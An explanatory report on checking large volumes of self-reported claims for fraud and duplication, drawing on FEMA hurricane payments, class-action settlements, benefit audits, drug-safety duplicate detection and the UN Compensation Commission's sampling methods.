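# Verifying large volumes of self-reported claims when fraud and duplication are likely

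## What makes large volumes of self-reported claims hard to verify?

Compensation funds, class-action settlements and incident-reporting systems all depend on claims, which are statements by an interested party that an event, a loss or a result occurred. The administrator, which receives the claims and decides what to pay, record or reject, rarely witnessed any of the events and usually has far more claims than people to investigate them. By February 2006, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had made 2.6 million payments to individuals and households after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005. Levine (2026), in *Evenflo Settlement Payments*, reports 733,298 claim forms for a $3.5 million settlement over children's booster seats. That is less than five dollars per form before lawyers' fees, so paying a clerk to spend ten minutes on each could cost about as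 much as the whole fund.

### One claim and four questions

Take one ordinary claim from the hurricane programme. A man registers with FEMA, gives his name, his Social Security number and an address in the disaster area, and receives the $2,000 that FEMA was paying for immediate needs. Four questions bear on the payment:

1. Is he a real person, and distinct from everyone who has already claimed?
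2. Did the event happen, that is, did the storm damage his home?
3. Does the case qualify under the rules, which required that the storm had displaced him from his main residence?
4. Is the amount right?

*Hurricanes Katrina and Rita Disaster Relief* (Kutz and Ryan, 2006) describes a man who received a relief payment and told auditors that the storm had done him no damage. Kutz and Ryan led the forensic audit for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. The man's payment passed because the audit tested only identity, address and duplication, and he was a real person with a valid identification number who lived in a declared disaster area.

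A check that settles one of the four questions may not settle the others. The same investigators registered an empty lot in Louisiana as a damaged home. FEMA replied that an inspection had confirmed the damage, but nobody had visited. FEMA had relied on geospatial mapping, which can show that a storm wrecked a neighbourhood but evidently could not show whether a house had stood on that lot. FEMA then accepted a made-up driver's licence as proof of residence, and its payments reached about $6,000. In other cases, over 1,000 registrations used the names and numbers of prison inmates, who were real people but had not been driven from their homes by a hurricane. A claimant can also pass checks on the first three questions and still get too much, as when FEMA paid people's hotel bills and sent them rent money for the same weeks.

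Kutz and Ryan drew 250 payments at random and analysed 247, leaving out three that recipients had returned. Of the 247, 39 failed, some on more than one count. In 26, the address was not the claimant's main residence, and three of those addresses did not exist. Twelve repeated details from an earlier registration, and two had invalid Social Security numbers. Checking Social Security numbers alone would have caught two of the 39.

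Health insurance has the same gap on a larger scale. Sparrow (2009), in *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, told a US Senate subcommittee that insurers had become good at checking that a bill followed the rules but had almost no routine way to check that the treatment took place. He advised an imaginary thief to "learn to bill your lies correctly", because a computer would then pay the claims in full and on time.

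### Duplicates, exaggeration and fabrication

Bad submissions differ in kind, and a check built for one kind can miss another entirely.

A duplicate is two or more submissions about the same person and event. Many are innocent, as when a claimant hears nothing and files again, or two nurses report the same fall. Others are deliberate attempts to get paid twice. The record often doesn't show which kind a duplicate is. In one case from the hurricane sample, FEMA paid rent on two registrations that shared both a damaged address and a current address. Two housemates could have filed in good faith, or one person could have filed under two names. Record linkage, the statistical comparison of records, can suggest that two submissions belong together, but it cannot show the motive.

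The motive is easier to guess in extreme cases. Foley & Lardner's *A Trap for the Unwary*, a law firm's note on settlement fraud, cites a California case in which nearly 5,500 claims came from one internet address and nearly 1,000 listed the same single-family home. Strategic duplication starts to become fabrication when the filer uses a different name each time. One FEMA registrant used 13 Social Security numbers, only one of which was the registrant's own, and collected about $139,000.

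Exaggerated claims are hard to detect because they are partly true. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions checks a random sample of benefit claims every year. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) found that 21% of claims for Universal Credit, the main payment for people on low incomes, were overpaid, but only 7% of reviews found a claimant who did not meet the eligibility rules. So about two in three overpaid claimants seem to have been entitled to some payment but received too much, often because they had under-declared earnings or savings. Checks for invented people would find none of these cases.

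Fabricated claims, in which the claimant, event or evidence is invented, tend to come in batches. Sparrow imagines a crook who buys a list of patients' identity numbers, of which perhaps one in a hundred belongs to someone dead, deported or in prison. If the insurer automatically rejects the bills for those patients and pays the other 99%, the crook learns which numbers to remove from his list. The ratio is Sparrow's supposition, and he says that no empirical evidence exists on the size of such schemes. His practical point, that an impossible claim is evidence about every other claim from the same source, doesn't depend on the ratio.

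Many false claims involve no dishonesty. DWP estimates that it overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending, and it attributes 2.2 percentage points to fraud, 0.6 to claimants' mistakes and 0.4 to officials' errors. It therefore matters whether an administrator flagged a claim, rejected it, or proved it false. In the booster-seat settlement, according to Levine, the administrator denied 657,513 of the 697,945 online claims from people to whom it had sent no notice, because they showed significant indicators of fraud. Claims with fewer than three indicators passed the screen. The administrator flagged and rejected all 657,513 claims, but the count doesn't prove that any particular one was false. Tillipman (2026), in testimony to the US Congress, calls fraud "a legal conclusion", which is a good reason not to use the word for a screening score.

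### Who gains from a false report, and who gains from silence

A compensation fund pays for losses from a disaster, a war or a wrong, and usually sets each claimant's award individually. People gain by inventing or exaggerating losses, and the administrator is under pressure to pay before checking the claims. But haste explains only part of the problem. Of the 39 failed hurricane payments, 17 were emergency money that FEMA typically sent before any inspection. The other 22 were for rent, repairs and replacement, for which FEMA said it applied much stricter requirements.

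In a claims-made settlement, a defendant agrees to pay the members of an affected group who file a claim. The group may be everyone who bought a certain product, but the administrator may have no list of buyers, and few buyers keep receipts. Each payment is small (Levine estimates $22 to $40 per booster seat), so one false claim brings in little, but a fraudster can use software to file thousands. Claims Journal's *US Class Action Settlements Flooded With Fraudulent Claims by Scammers* (2024) describes an eyelash serum settlement of a little over $6 million that drew 6.5 million claims. The administrators deemed just over 110,000 of them valid, fewer than 2%. Foley & Lardner point out that when the fund is fixed, payments to false claimants reduce what genuine claimants receive.

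Incident-reporting systems collect accounts of things that went wrong so that others can prevent a repeat. The reporter usually gains nothing and may face an inspection or a lawsuit, so the larger worry here is that incidents go unreported. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes how the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients and then asked the hospitals about them. Hospitals answered for 266 of the events, and 49% of those were missing from their own incident systems. An earlier HHS OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that such systems captured only 14% of harm events.

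Patient harm can go unrecorded without anyone hiding it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that in many cases staff did not regard the event as harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Hospitals also failed to report some events they had recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required hospitals to report to outside authorities, of which hospitals had reported five. With only 15 events, the one-third rate is very rough.

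The setting does not fully predict the motive. A competitor or someone with a grudge can also flood an incident system with reports, and several honest witnesses to one incident will each report it.

### Base rate, recall and precision

How far to trust a flag depends on four quantities. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are in fact false or duplicated, before any check. Recall is the share of those bad submissions that a check catches. A false positive is a genuine submission that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine submissions to which this happens. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that are truly bad. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

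precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When few claims are false, even a fairly accurate check can flag more genuine claims than false ones. Suppose that 100,000 claims arrive and 2% are false. A check that catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 false claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 genuine ones. Only about 27% of the 6,700 flagged claims would be false, so rejecting them all would turn away nearly three honest claimants for every dishonest one.

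If 60% of the claims are false, the same check flags 54,000 false claims and 2,000 genuine ones, and its precision rises to about 96%.

| Base rate | False claims flagged | Genuine claims flagged | Precision | False claims among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 21% | 18,900 | 3,950 | 83% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 54,000 | 2,000 | 96% | 14% |

The first two rows are realistic. DWP found overpayment in 2 in 100 State Pension claims and 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims. Overpayments include officials' errors as well as false claims, but the gap shows how much base rates can differ between programmes run by one department. The last column rises along with precision because, where fraud is more common, flagged and passed claims are both more likely to be false. At a base rate of 60%, about one in seven claims that pass the check is false.

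### Why the base rate is usually unknown

The number of flags does not reveal the base rate, because it also depends on the screen's recall and false positive rate, and the administrator seldom knows either. In the booster-seat case, the published totals are consistent with different base rates, even assuming that all 40,432 online claims the administrator approved were genuine. If the screen never flagged an honest claimant, 94% of the online claims were false. If it flagged half of the honest claimants, 88% were false and another 40,432 genuine buyers got nothing.

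Counting confirmed cases is no more reliable, because successful fraud leaves no case to count. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) gives this as a main reason why no reliable figure had existed for fraud against the US government. GAO used a simulation that combined adjudicated, detected and undetected fraud to estimate annual losses at between $233 billion and $521 billion. The White House budget office disputed the estimate, and such a wide range depends heavily on its assumptions. In the hurricane programme, the random sample implied about $1 billion in improper or potentially fraudulent payments, while GAO later reported that FEMA had identified about $290 million.

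Risk-based audits err in the opposite direction. They find more fraud per claim because they select claims that look suspicious. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from Britain's National Audit Office, reports that a machine-learning model for Universal Credit advances was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. Treating the fraud rate among the model's picks as the rate for all claims would overstate fraud severalfold.

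The remaining option, short of examining every claim, is a random audit, which closely examines claims chosen by chance. Every claim has a known chance of selection regardless of how suspicious it looks, so the share of bad claims in the sample will, on average over repeated draws, equal the share in the whole. The sample can be small because the estimate's precision depends on the number of claims drawn and hardly at all on how many exist. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n*, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Thirty-nine failures in 247 payments give 16%, plus or minus 4.5 points, for a population of 2.6 million. In dollars the range was wider, $600 million to $1.4 billion, because payments vary in size. DWP staff had looked at 1.15 million Universal Credit claims under a targeted programme by March 2025, but the official rate of fraud and error is based on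 a random sample. In the latest year, that sample had 13,043 claims across six benefits, about 0.05% of those in payment, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026).

Random selection removes bias in choosing claims, but it does not help an auditor recognise a false one. Sparrow told Corporate Crime Reporter (2009) that American health officials sampled claims at random but did not review them seriously. From 1996 to 2002, federal auditors randomly sampled paid Medicare bills and asked providers to mail in the medical records. The auditors assumed the records were truthful and did not speak to most of the patients. The first study found overpayments of 14% and later ones found 6% to 7%, but Sparrow argues that none of them could have detected the most basic fraud, billing for treatment that never happened.

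An audit can also overestimate fraud. DWP classes a case as fraud if it suspects intent, a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. It also assumes fraud when a claimant does not supply the evidence it requested and the claim ends. When DWP began reversing that assumption for people who later claimed again and supplied the evidence, its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for the previous year fell by £130 million.

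Even a flawless random audit of incident reports would measure only the errors in what people submitted. The inspector general found the half of hospital harm events that were missing from the reports by starting with patients instead of reports.

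## How are duplicates found among millions of reports?

Some duplicates are easy to find because both copies have the same case number. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* (2026) used side-effect reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and kept only the latest report for each case number. But if a patient and her doctor separately report the same rash, their reports get different numbers, and the duplicate can only be found by comparing what the reports contain. A file of *n* records has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of reports. For 2.69 million records, roughly the number of FEMA's hurricane payments, there are about 3.6 trillion pairs, far too many to check by hand.

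Record linkage reduces the work in stages. The administrator cleans the fields, selects the pairs worth comparing, scores each pair, sets a threshold, sends doubtful pairs to a human reviewer and merges the records that belong together.

### Cleaning and blocking

Cleaning puts the same fact into the same form in every report. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects from medicines and vaccines. VigiBase held 44 million reports in January 2026. Standard codes replace the many names for each drug and symptom. When the matching software compares the dates on two reports, it skips any date of 1 January, because some organisations used to enter that date when they didn't know the month and day. Without that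 rule, many reports about different people would seem to share a date.

Names need a looser comparison. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) describes measures such as Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one spelling into another. Cleaning the data can also fill in missing fields. For *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), reviewers sorted 2,297 FDA reports by hand and found 901 that belonged to 237 sets of duplicates. When the age or sex field was blank, as it was in 120 reports, they looked for the answer in the written narrative. Their corrections raised the share of sets that agreed on age by 14 percentage points and on sex by 12.

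Blocking limits comparison to pairs of reports that share a chosen feature. In VigiBase, two reports are compared only if they have at least one drug in common and at least one reaction from the same broad class of disorder. A true duplicate that lacks the shared feature is therefore never scored.

Suppose a file of a million records contains 50,000 pairs that are true duplicates. Comparing every record with every other would mean checking about 500 billion pairs. Blocking on birth date, which means comparing only records with the same birth date, would reduce that to about 50 million if two strangers share a birth date one time in 10,000. If two records of the same person agree on birth date 95% of the time, it would also miss 2,500 of the true duplicates. A second pass that blocks on something else, such as postcode, can recover many of those.

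With simple methods, deciding which pairs are true duplicates is now harder than comparing them quickly. Barrett and colleagues report that their software compares about a billion pairs a second on one large server, so 3.6 trillion pairs would take about an hour.

### Scoring a pair

The standard scoring method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to open-source linkage software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, explains it with two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person, and it mostly reflects data quality. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people, so it measures coincidence. Agreement on a field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally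 negative. Each additional point doubles the odds that the two records match.

Here are two records with the same birth date and sex but different surnames:

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | agrees | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.98 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Surname | differs | 0.9 | 0.001 | −3.3 |
| Total | | | | +10.9 |

A total of 10.9 multiplies the odds of a match by about 1,900, but the pair is still unlikely to be a duplicate because so few pairs in the file are. In the million-record file, the chance that any two records match before they are compared is 50,000 in 500 billion, or one in 10 million, which is about −23.3 on the same scale. Adding 10.9 gives −12.4, or a chance of about one in 5,400 that the pair is a duplicate. The file holds about 50 million pairs of records from strangers who share a birth date, and this pair is much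 more likely to be one of those than two claims from a woman who changed her surname.

Even if the surnames agreed, the chance that the two records were duplicates would only rise to about 63%. In a file of 1,000 records with duplicates at the same rate, the same three agreements would raise that chance above 99.9%. An administrator who tests a matching rule on a small pilot and then applies it unchanged to the full file can therefore expect many more false matches than the pilot showed.

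Adding the weights amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that once we know whether two records match, agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another. Twins violate this condition because they share a birth date, a surname and usually an address. The formula treats these as three separate coincidences, although being twins explains all three. Drug reports constantly violate the condition too, because a drug and its best-known side effect tend to appear together.

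### Threshold, review and merging

Most systems use two thresholds to sort pairs of reports into three groups. The IWeb Administrator Guide's *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, which Arizona's health department publishes for its registry software, lists these as match, non-match and unsure. Where the thresholds should be set depends on the harm a mistake would do. A statistician counting side effects can tolerate some wrongly removed reports, but a compensation fund that wrongly merges two claims leaves an honest person unpaid.

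Human review doesn't fully make up for a bad threshold. Barrett and colleagues describe reviewers at national drug regulators who misclassified some of the true duplicates they were shown because they were overwhelmed by false alarms. Reviewers also can't always know whether two reports are duplicates. The annotation guide in an earlier version of the study, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues' *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025), instructs annotators to judge each pair "as if you had to place a bet". Two annotators who did so reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

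If report A matches B, and B matches C, a system that simply follows the links will merge all three even when A and C have little in common. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, avoids this by requiring every pair within a group to be a suspected duplicate, according to its *Deduplication through vigiMatch*. The most complete report then represents the group. Analysts switch this filter on in the search settings, so the other reports stay in the database. Keeping them seems wise, because Janiczak and colleagues say that critical information sometimes appears in one report of a set and not in another, and that they know of no published research on which report to keep.

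### The WHO drug-safety database

VigiBase has the longest public record of duplicate detection on this scale. Duplicates there can make a harmless drug look dangerous or hide a real danger by inflating the background counts that analysts use for comparison.

In *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance*, Norén, Orre and colleagues (2007) based the original method on the hit-miss model, which is related to the Fellegi-Sunter score. A match on a rare value raises the score more than a match on a common one, so two reports that both name dronedarone, a seldom-reported heart drug, score higher than two that both name paracetamol. A mismatch lowers the score by an amount that depends on the field, not the value. Different symptoms lower it less than different drugs, because two coders often choose different terms for the same symptom. A blank field doesn't change the score. Norén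 and colleagues also added a correction for fields that tend to occur together. Their method identified the most likely duplicate of a given report 94.7% of the time. In separating true duplicates from random matches, it had 63% recall and 71% precision.

Seven years later, in *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014) tested the method, by then named vigiMatch, on reports from 2000 to 2010. National regulators checked the flagged reports against their own files. Confirmed or likely duplicates made up 86% of the flagged reports in Britain, 64% in Denmark and 33% in Spain.

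Despite the seemingly poor Spanish figure, 89% of the duplicates that Spain confirmed were new to the Spanish centre, even though it already ran its own rule-based checks. The share was 60% in Britain and 38% in Denmark. In each country, fewer than 10% of the flagged reports were entirely unrelated. Most false alarms were related reports, such as those describing two different reactions in one patient.

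Routine use exposed a worse weakness in the hit-miss model: it calculated rarity from worldwide reports, so it gave too much weight to matches on treatments that were common locally. In one African country, a quarter of all reports named at least one of three drugs and a sixth named the same reaction, though all of them were rare globally. The older version flagged a man and a woman there as one patient because they had taken those drugs and had the same reaction within a day of each other. It also raised so many false alarms on vaccine reports that the centre stopped using it for vaccines.

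Barrett and colleagues' redesign, vigiMatch2025, measures rarity within each country. It compares all the dates in two reports, including those in the written narrative, while the older version used only the date the reaction began. It also has separate classifiers for medicines and vaccines. Each is a linear support vector machine, which learns from labelled pairs of reports how much weight to give each kind of evidence, then adds up the weighted evidence. People who get the same vaccine are often similar in age, for example, so matching ages count for less in the vaccine classifier. A reviewer can still see which fields produced a score.

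For recall, the researchers used confirmed duplicates from outside their own centre, keeping half for the final test:

| Source | Medicine pairs | Vaccine pairs | How the source identified them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FDA, first set | 131 | 0 | Two reviewers, with a third for disagreements |
| US FDA, second set | 555 | 0 | FDA software, then one reviewer |
| Netherlands | 1,121 | 104 | Mostly a field that cites an earlier case number |
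| Spain | 1,732 | 38 | Almost all from the same field |
| United Kingdom | 7,260 | 183 | All from the same field |

The new version found 40% to 86% of the known duplicate pairs in the medicine test sets, against 24% to 53% for the older version. In the vaccine sets it found 80% to 85%. The highest figures probably overstate how well the software would perform on the wider database, because it uses the same cited case numbers that identified most of the European pairs. Few duplicates in the wider database have such a number. Barrett and colleagues therefore repeated the test without that input, and the new version still beat the old one on every set of medicine pairs. The vaccine results also depend on few cases, with only 38 pairs from Spain.

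Those sets contain only duplicates, so they can't be used to measure how often the software wrongly flags separate reports. To measure precision, the researchers fed it random pairs until it had flagged 100. For medicines, this took 20.5 billion pairs. A doctor judged 54 of the 100 to be true duplicates, compared with 41 for the older version and 92 for vaccines. With samples of 100, the margin of error on the two medicine figures is about ten points either way, so the gap between 54 and 41 could be due to chance. The true precision may also be higher than 54%, because the doctor saw only anonymised records. One pair counted as an error was practically identical, but the reports gave no ages or dates that could confirm whether they were duplicates.

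If the sample that produced the 54% figure is representative, the software would flag roughly 1.8 million medicine pairs in the database, about 800,000 of them wrongly.

The differences between countries are the most instructive part. Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on every possible pair from three countries, and the doctor checked 15 flagged pairs per version in each:

| Country | Reports | Older version: reports it would remove | True duplicates in 15 flagged pairs | 2025 version: reports it would remove | True duplicates in 15 flagged pairs |
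|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African country A | 19,042 | 5,679 | 0 | 286 | 6 |
| African country B | 4,363 | 860 | 0 | 120 | 13 |
| European country | 1,004 | 28 | 8 | 17 | 6 |

The older version would have removed 30% of country A's reports, but the doctor could not confirm a single duplicate among the 15 pairs sampled. With so few pairs, the true rate could be almost one in five, but even then most of the flagged pairs would have been separate cases. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the new version is better in every way they measured. This slightly overstates the results in the European row, though the sample there is too small to show that the new version is worse. Barrett and colleagues also left out reports about COVID-19 vaccines, whose reporting patterns they considered atypical, so the 92% does not show how well the software would handle reports from the largest vaccination campaign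 on record.

### Why true duplicates escape

Real duplicates often differ in some details. Of the 237 sets of duplicates that Janiczak and colleagues studied, only 16% agreed on all seven fields compared. The coded reactions matched in 29% of the sets and the suspect drugs in 70%.

A single error can cause a true duplicate to be rejected even when much else matches. In one true pair from the 2025 supplement, Barrett and colleagues found five matching drugs, three matching reactions and a patient age of 48 in both narratives, but one report's age field held 42 to 43. The pair scored high enough to be flagged, but a separate rule rejects pairs whose age, sex and dates disagree overall, and the wrong age triggered it.

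The correction for linked fields can also go wrong. Two reports that seemed to describe the same child shared three vaccines and eight reactions. The shared vaccines added 7.4 points to the match score and the shared reactions added 10.0, but the correction subtracted 22.2 because the vaccines and reactions nearly always occurred together in that country, so agreement on eleven items counted against a match. Barrett and colleagues call this incorrect and attribute it to an approximation that fails when correlations are extremely high.

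Anonymisation removes the most useful evidence. VigiBase no longer receives patients' initials, and national centres do not pass on all the details they hold. Some confirmed duplicates in the test sets contain too little information for even a human to recognise them, which limits the recall any algorithm can achieve.

All of these failures are accidental. A fraudster who wants to be paid twice will alter whichever field carries the most weight. In the worked example, a false birth date on the second claim would change that field's weight from +13.2 to −4.3 and divide the odds of a match by about 190,000. If the administrator had blocked on birth date, the software would never compare the two claims. The hurricane registrant who used 13 Social Security numbers would have defeated any system that relied on those numbers. The drug-safety studies tested duplicates from ordinary reporting, not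 disguised ones, so a compensation fund's recall would probably be lower. But a fraudster has to receive the money somewhere, and a bank account or postal address is harder to vary than a name.

### Separate events with a common cause

The opposite error is to merge reports that look alike because one cause produced several real events. Barrett and colleagues' annotation guide classifies these as "otherwise related", a category that covers reports about members of one family, patients in one study, people in one lawsuit, users of one contaminated product and children vaccinated in the same school class. These reports are not independent, but they are not duplicates. If one bad batch makes ten people ill, ten reports with the same drug, symptoms and date are correct, and merging them would hide the size of the problem.

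Similar paperwork can make separate cases look like duplicates, even when they have no common cause. The 2025 vaccine classifier flagged two baby girls as one patient, although their reactions began 18 months apart. Both reports had unusually many entries under reactions, most of which were diagnostic tests and their results. Twenty-nine of these entries matched and 86 did not, but the matches still raised the pair's score above the threshold.

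Better weights cannot fully solve this, because the evidence for a duplicate and for a shared cause is largely the same. Personal details such as age, sex or body weight usually distinguish the two, but anonymisation tends to remove them. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns users to interpret deduplicated figures carefully where reports come from mass treatment programmes, such as those for tuberculosis. Barrett and colleagues suggest using a second classifier to separate duplicates from related reports. It would check only the pairs that the first had flagged, so it could be slower and more sophisticated, and they mention large language models as one option.

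### Text embeddings and language models

Written narratives might help where coded fields fail. Janiczak and colleagues tested text embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The median similarity score was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random pairs of non-duplicates. A cutoff of 0.72 caught 96% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 6% of the other pairs.

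That comparison was too easy, since two random reports usually concern different drugs. Janiczak and colleagues then compared only reports from the same safety review, which all concern one drug or drug class and one type of harm. The median similarity for non-duplicates rose to 0.67, and a cutoff that caught 92% of the duplicates wrongly flagged 30% of the other pairs. A review of 200 reports contains 19,900 pairs, so that error rate would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms. With so many errors, embeddings can help rank pairs for a reviewer but cannot determine which are duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues also consider it impractical to compare every pair in the FDA's database this way. They did not test deliberately paraphrased text, which a fraudster would now use a chatbot to produce.

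For large language models, the most informative test used company records, not incident reports. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models a group of records from one French company and asked whether a new record belonged with them, changing only the size of the group. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of records from similarly named companies when the group had one record and 24.5% when it had sixteen. Claude Haiku 5.5's error rate rose from 0% to 22%, and the rates for six open-weight models rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

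The models also found far more of the true matches as the groups grew (Sonnet 5's recall rose from 11% to 71%), but mostly because they accepted records more readily. Their ability to tell companies apart improved only modestly. One mistake also made another more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one genuine member of a four-record group with a record from the wrong company, the model Qwen2.5-32B accepted another record from that wrong company 55% of the time, up from 31%. For an administrator, this means that the largest groups, which look best supported, may be the most likely to take in records that don't belong.

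The effect disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian records whose full addresses already identified the company. It appeared where each record alone was weak evidence. Anonymised incident reports seem closer to that case, although nobody has shown that the result applies to them. Han and colleagues found that a stricter threshold, set using labelled examples, kept precision about as high as when each new record was compared with only the first in its group. For five of the six open models, the stricter threshold still found more true matches.

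Administrators choosing among tools have little neutral evidence. Kannangara, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2025) report in *A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* that a system from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia matched records more accurately than the open-source libraries Splink and Dedupe, but they work for the bank and built the system. In drug safety, Barrett and colleagues cite a review that found 25 papers on duplicate detection, most of which did not explain their methods or report how well those methods worked.

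## How do compensation commissions check claims too numerous to examine one by one?

After removing duplicates, an administrator still has to decide whether each remaining claimant suffered a loss and how large it was. The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) faced this task after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Around two million people had left the two countries by the end of February 1991, most of them destitute when they reached a neighbouring country. The UN Security Council set up the Commission in 1991 to compensate them, along with companies and governments, out of Iraq's oil revenue. McGovern (2009) explains in *Dispute System Design* that the Council had already confirmed Iraq's liability for any direct loss, so the Commission mainly had to settle who had lost what.

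The Commission received about 2.69 million claims for $352.5 billion, according to UNCC's *The Claims*, and awarded $52.4 billion on 1.5 million of them. Nearly a hundred governments filed on behalf of their citizens and companies. A secretariat in Geneva processed the claims, panels of outside commissioners recommended awards, and a Governing Council of diplomats approved them.

### Fixed sums and a lower standard of proof

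The Commission sorted individuals' claims into four categories and dealt first with A, B and C, which it considered urgent. UNCC gives these totals:

| Category | Loss | Claims filed | Claims awarded | Share of the money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Having to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 923,158 | 852,499 | 91% |
| B | Serious injury or a death in the family | 5,734 | 3,935 | 67% |
| C | Losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | 672,452 | 45% |
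| D | Losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | 10,343 | 20% |

Some of the unpaid claims may have been genuine but lacked a document or fell outside the rules. The category C total is especially hard to interpret because only about 430,000 of those claims went through the ordinary process, and much of the rest seems to come from a consolidated claim that Egypt filed for 915,527 workers.

Category A claimants received fixed sums. The first panel report on these claims, in UNCC's *Letter dated 3 November 1994 from the President of the Governing Council* (1994), lists these as $2,500 or $4,000 for an individual and $5,000 or $8,000 for a family. Anyone who chose the higher sum agreed not to claim in any other category. Claimants had to show only that they had left Iraq or Kuwait between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991.

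An administrator that pays a fixed sum doesn't have to check the size of each loss, only that the claimant exists, left and qualifies. Claimants can't gain by exaggerating their losses, although they could invent a family, and a wholly false claim costs the fund at most $8,000. The drawback is that a labourer who lost a suitcase gets the same payment as one who lost a houseful of furniture, unless the second files a documented claim in another category.

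Small fixed sums also limit how much checking is worth paying for. If one in ten claims for $2,500 were invalid, a perfect check would save an average of $250 per claim, so any check that cost more would lose money, leaving aside its deterrent effect. Individual examination costs far more. In 2002 and 2003, when the Commission was working mostly on large claims, it processed 8,730 of them and spent $87.7 million on administration, according to the *Report of the Board of Auditors to the Security Council* (2005). That is about $10,000 per claim, more than the largest category A payment, although some of the money went to distributing earlier awards.

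The Commission also lowered the standard of proof, especially for the smallest claims. Category A claimants had to provide "simple documentation" of their departure. Category C claimants had to provide the reasonable minimum of evidence in the circumstances, with more flexibility for smaller amounts, because people who flee a war often can't keep or obtain papers. A stricter standard would have stopped more false claims but also turned away more genuine refugees. The poorest would probably have suffered most. In UNCC's *Letter dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996), the category C panel reported that the quality of evidence for lost wages generally rose with income.

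### Matching claims to departure records

Governments entered the category A forms into a computer program and sent the data to Geneva on diskettes, without the supporting papers. The secretariat therefore began with third-party records (those not created by the claimant). Thirty governments and two international organisations supplied lists of people who had travelled, including flight and ship passenger lists, border-post registers, embassy evacuation lists and refugee camp rosters. Iraq supplied data on foreigners who had left its territory. These data were especially useful because Iraq, whose oil revenue funded the awards, had no obvious reason to help false claimants.

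A match against a list did not always qualify a claim for payment, because some lists did not show that the traveller had left within the qualifying dates. However, where a list described people as "scheduled to depart", the panel thought it safe to treat this as evidence that they had eventually left.

The panel also used the records to avoid rejecting genuine claims that contained mistakes. Several claimants misread "date of departure" on the form as the day they had left their own country to work in Kuwait, which could be years before the invasion. A simple date check would have rejected their claims, but the panel ignored the date on the form where a reliable record showed that the person had left during the qualifying period.

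The Commission had filled the first batch mainly with claims that had already matched, so computer matching verified more than 99% of its 53,845 claims. That rate does not represent category A as a whole. A later panel report, in UNCC's *Carta de fecha 27 de octubre de 1995* (1995), is a better guide. By the end of the third batch, the panel had resolved nearly 350,000 of more than 900,000 claims, most of them by matching, which means matching had settled fewer than two in five of all claims.

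Claims without a match needed another kind of check. The Commission did not reject them, because the lists were incomplete and poor data could prevent the computer from finding someone who was on them.

The panel's first report also compares the number of claims from each nationality with estimates of how many people had left. Egyptians filed about 290,000 claims, compared with about 500,000 departures. Sri Lankans filed 88,000, compared with 79,000 to 101,000 departures, and Vietnamese filed 16,000, compared with 16,000 departures. No nationality clearly had more claims than departures, but this is weak evidence that the claims were genuine, because tens of thousands of invented Egyptian claims would not have pushed the total above the number who left. A family claim also covers several people, so the numbers of claims and departures are not fully comparable.

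### What a random sample can and cannot settle

The Commission resolved more than 500,000 category A claims by sampling. It drew a random sample from each country, examined the attached evidence and applied the result to that country's other claims. It sampled each country separately because governments had prepared their claims in different ways. If 95% of one country's claims were valid and 50% of another's, pooling equal-sized samples from the two would give a rate of about 73%, which would be badly wrong for both.

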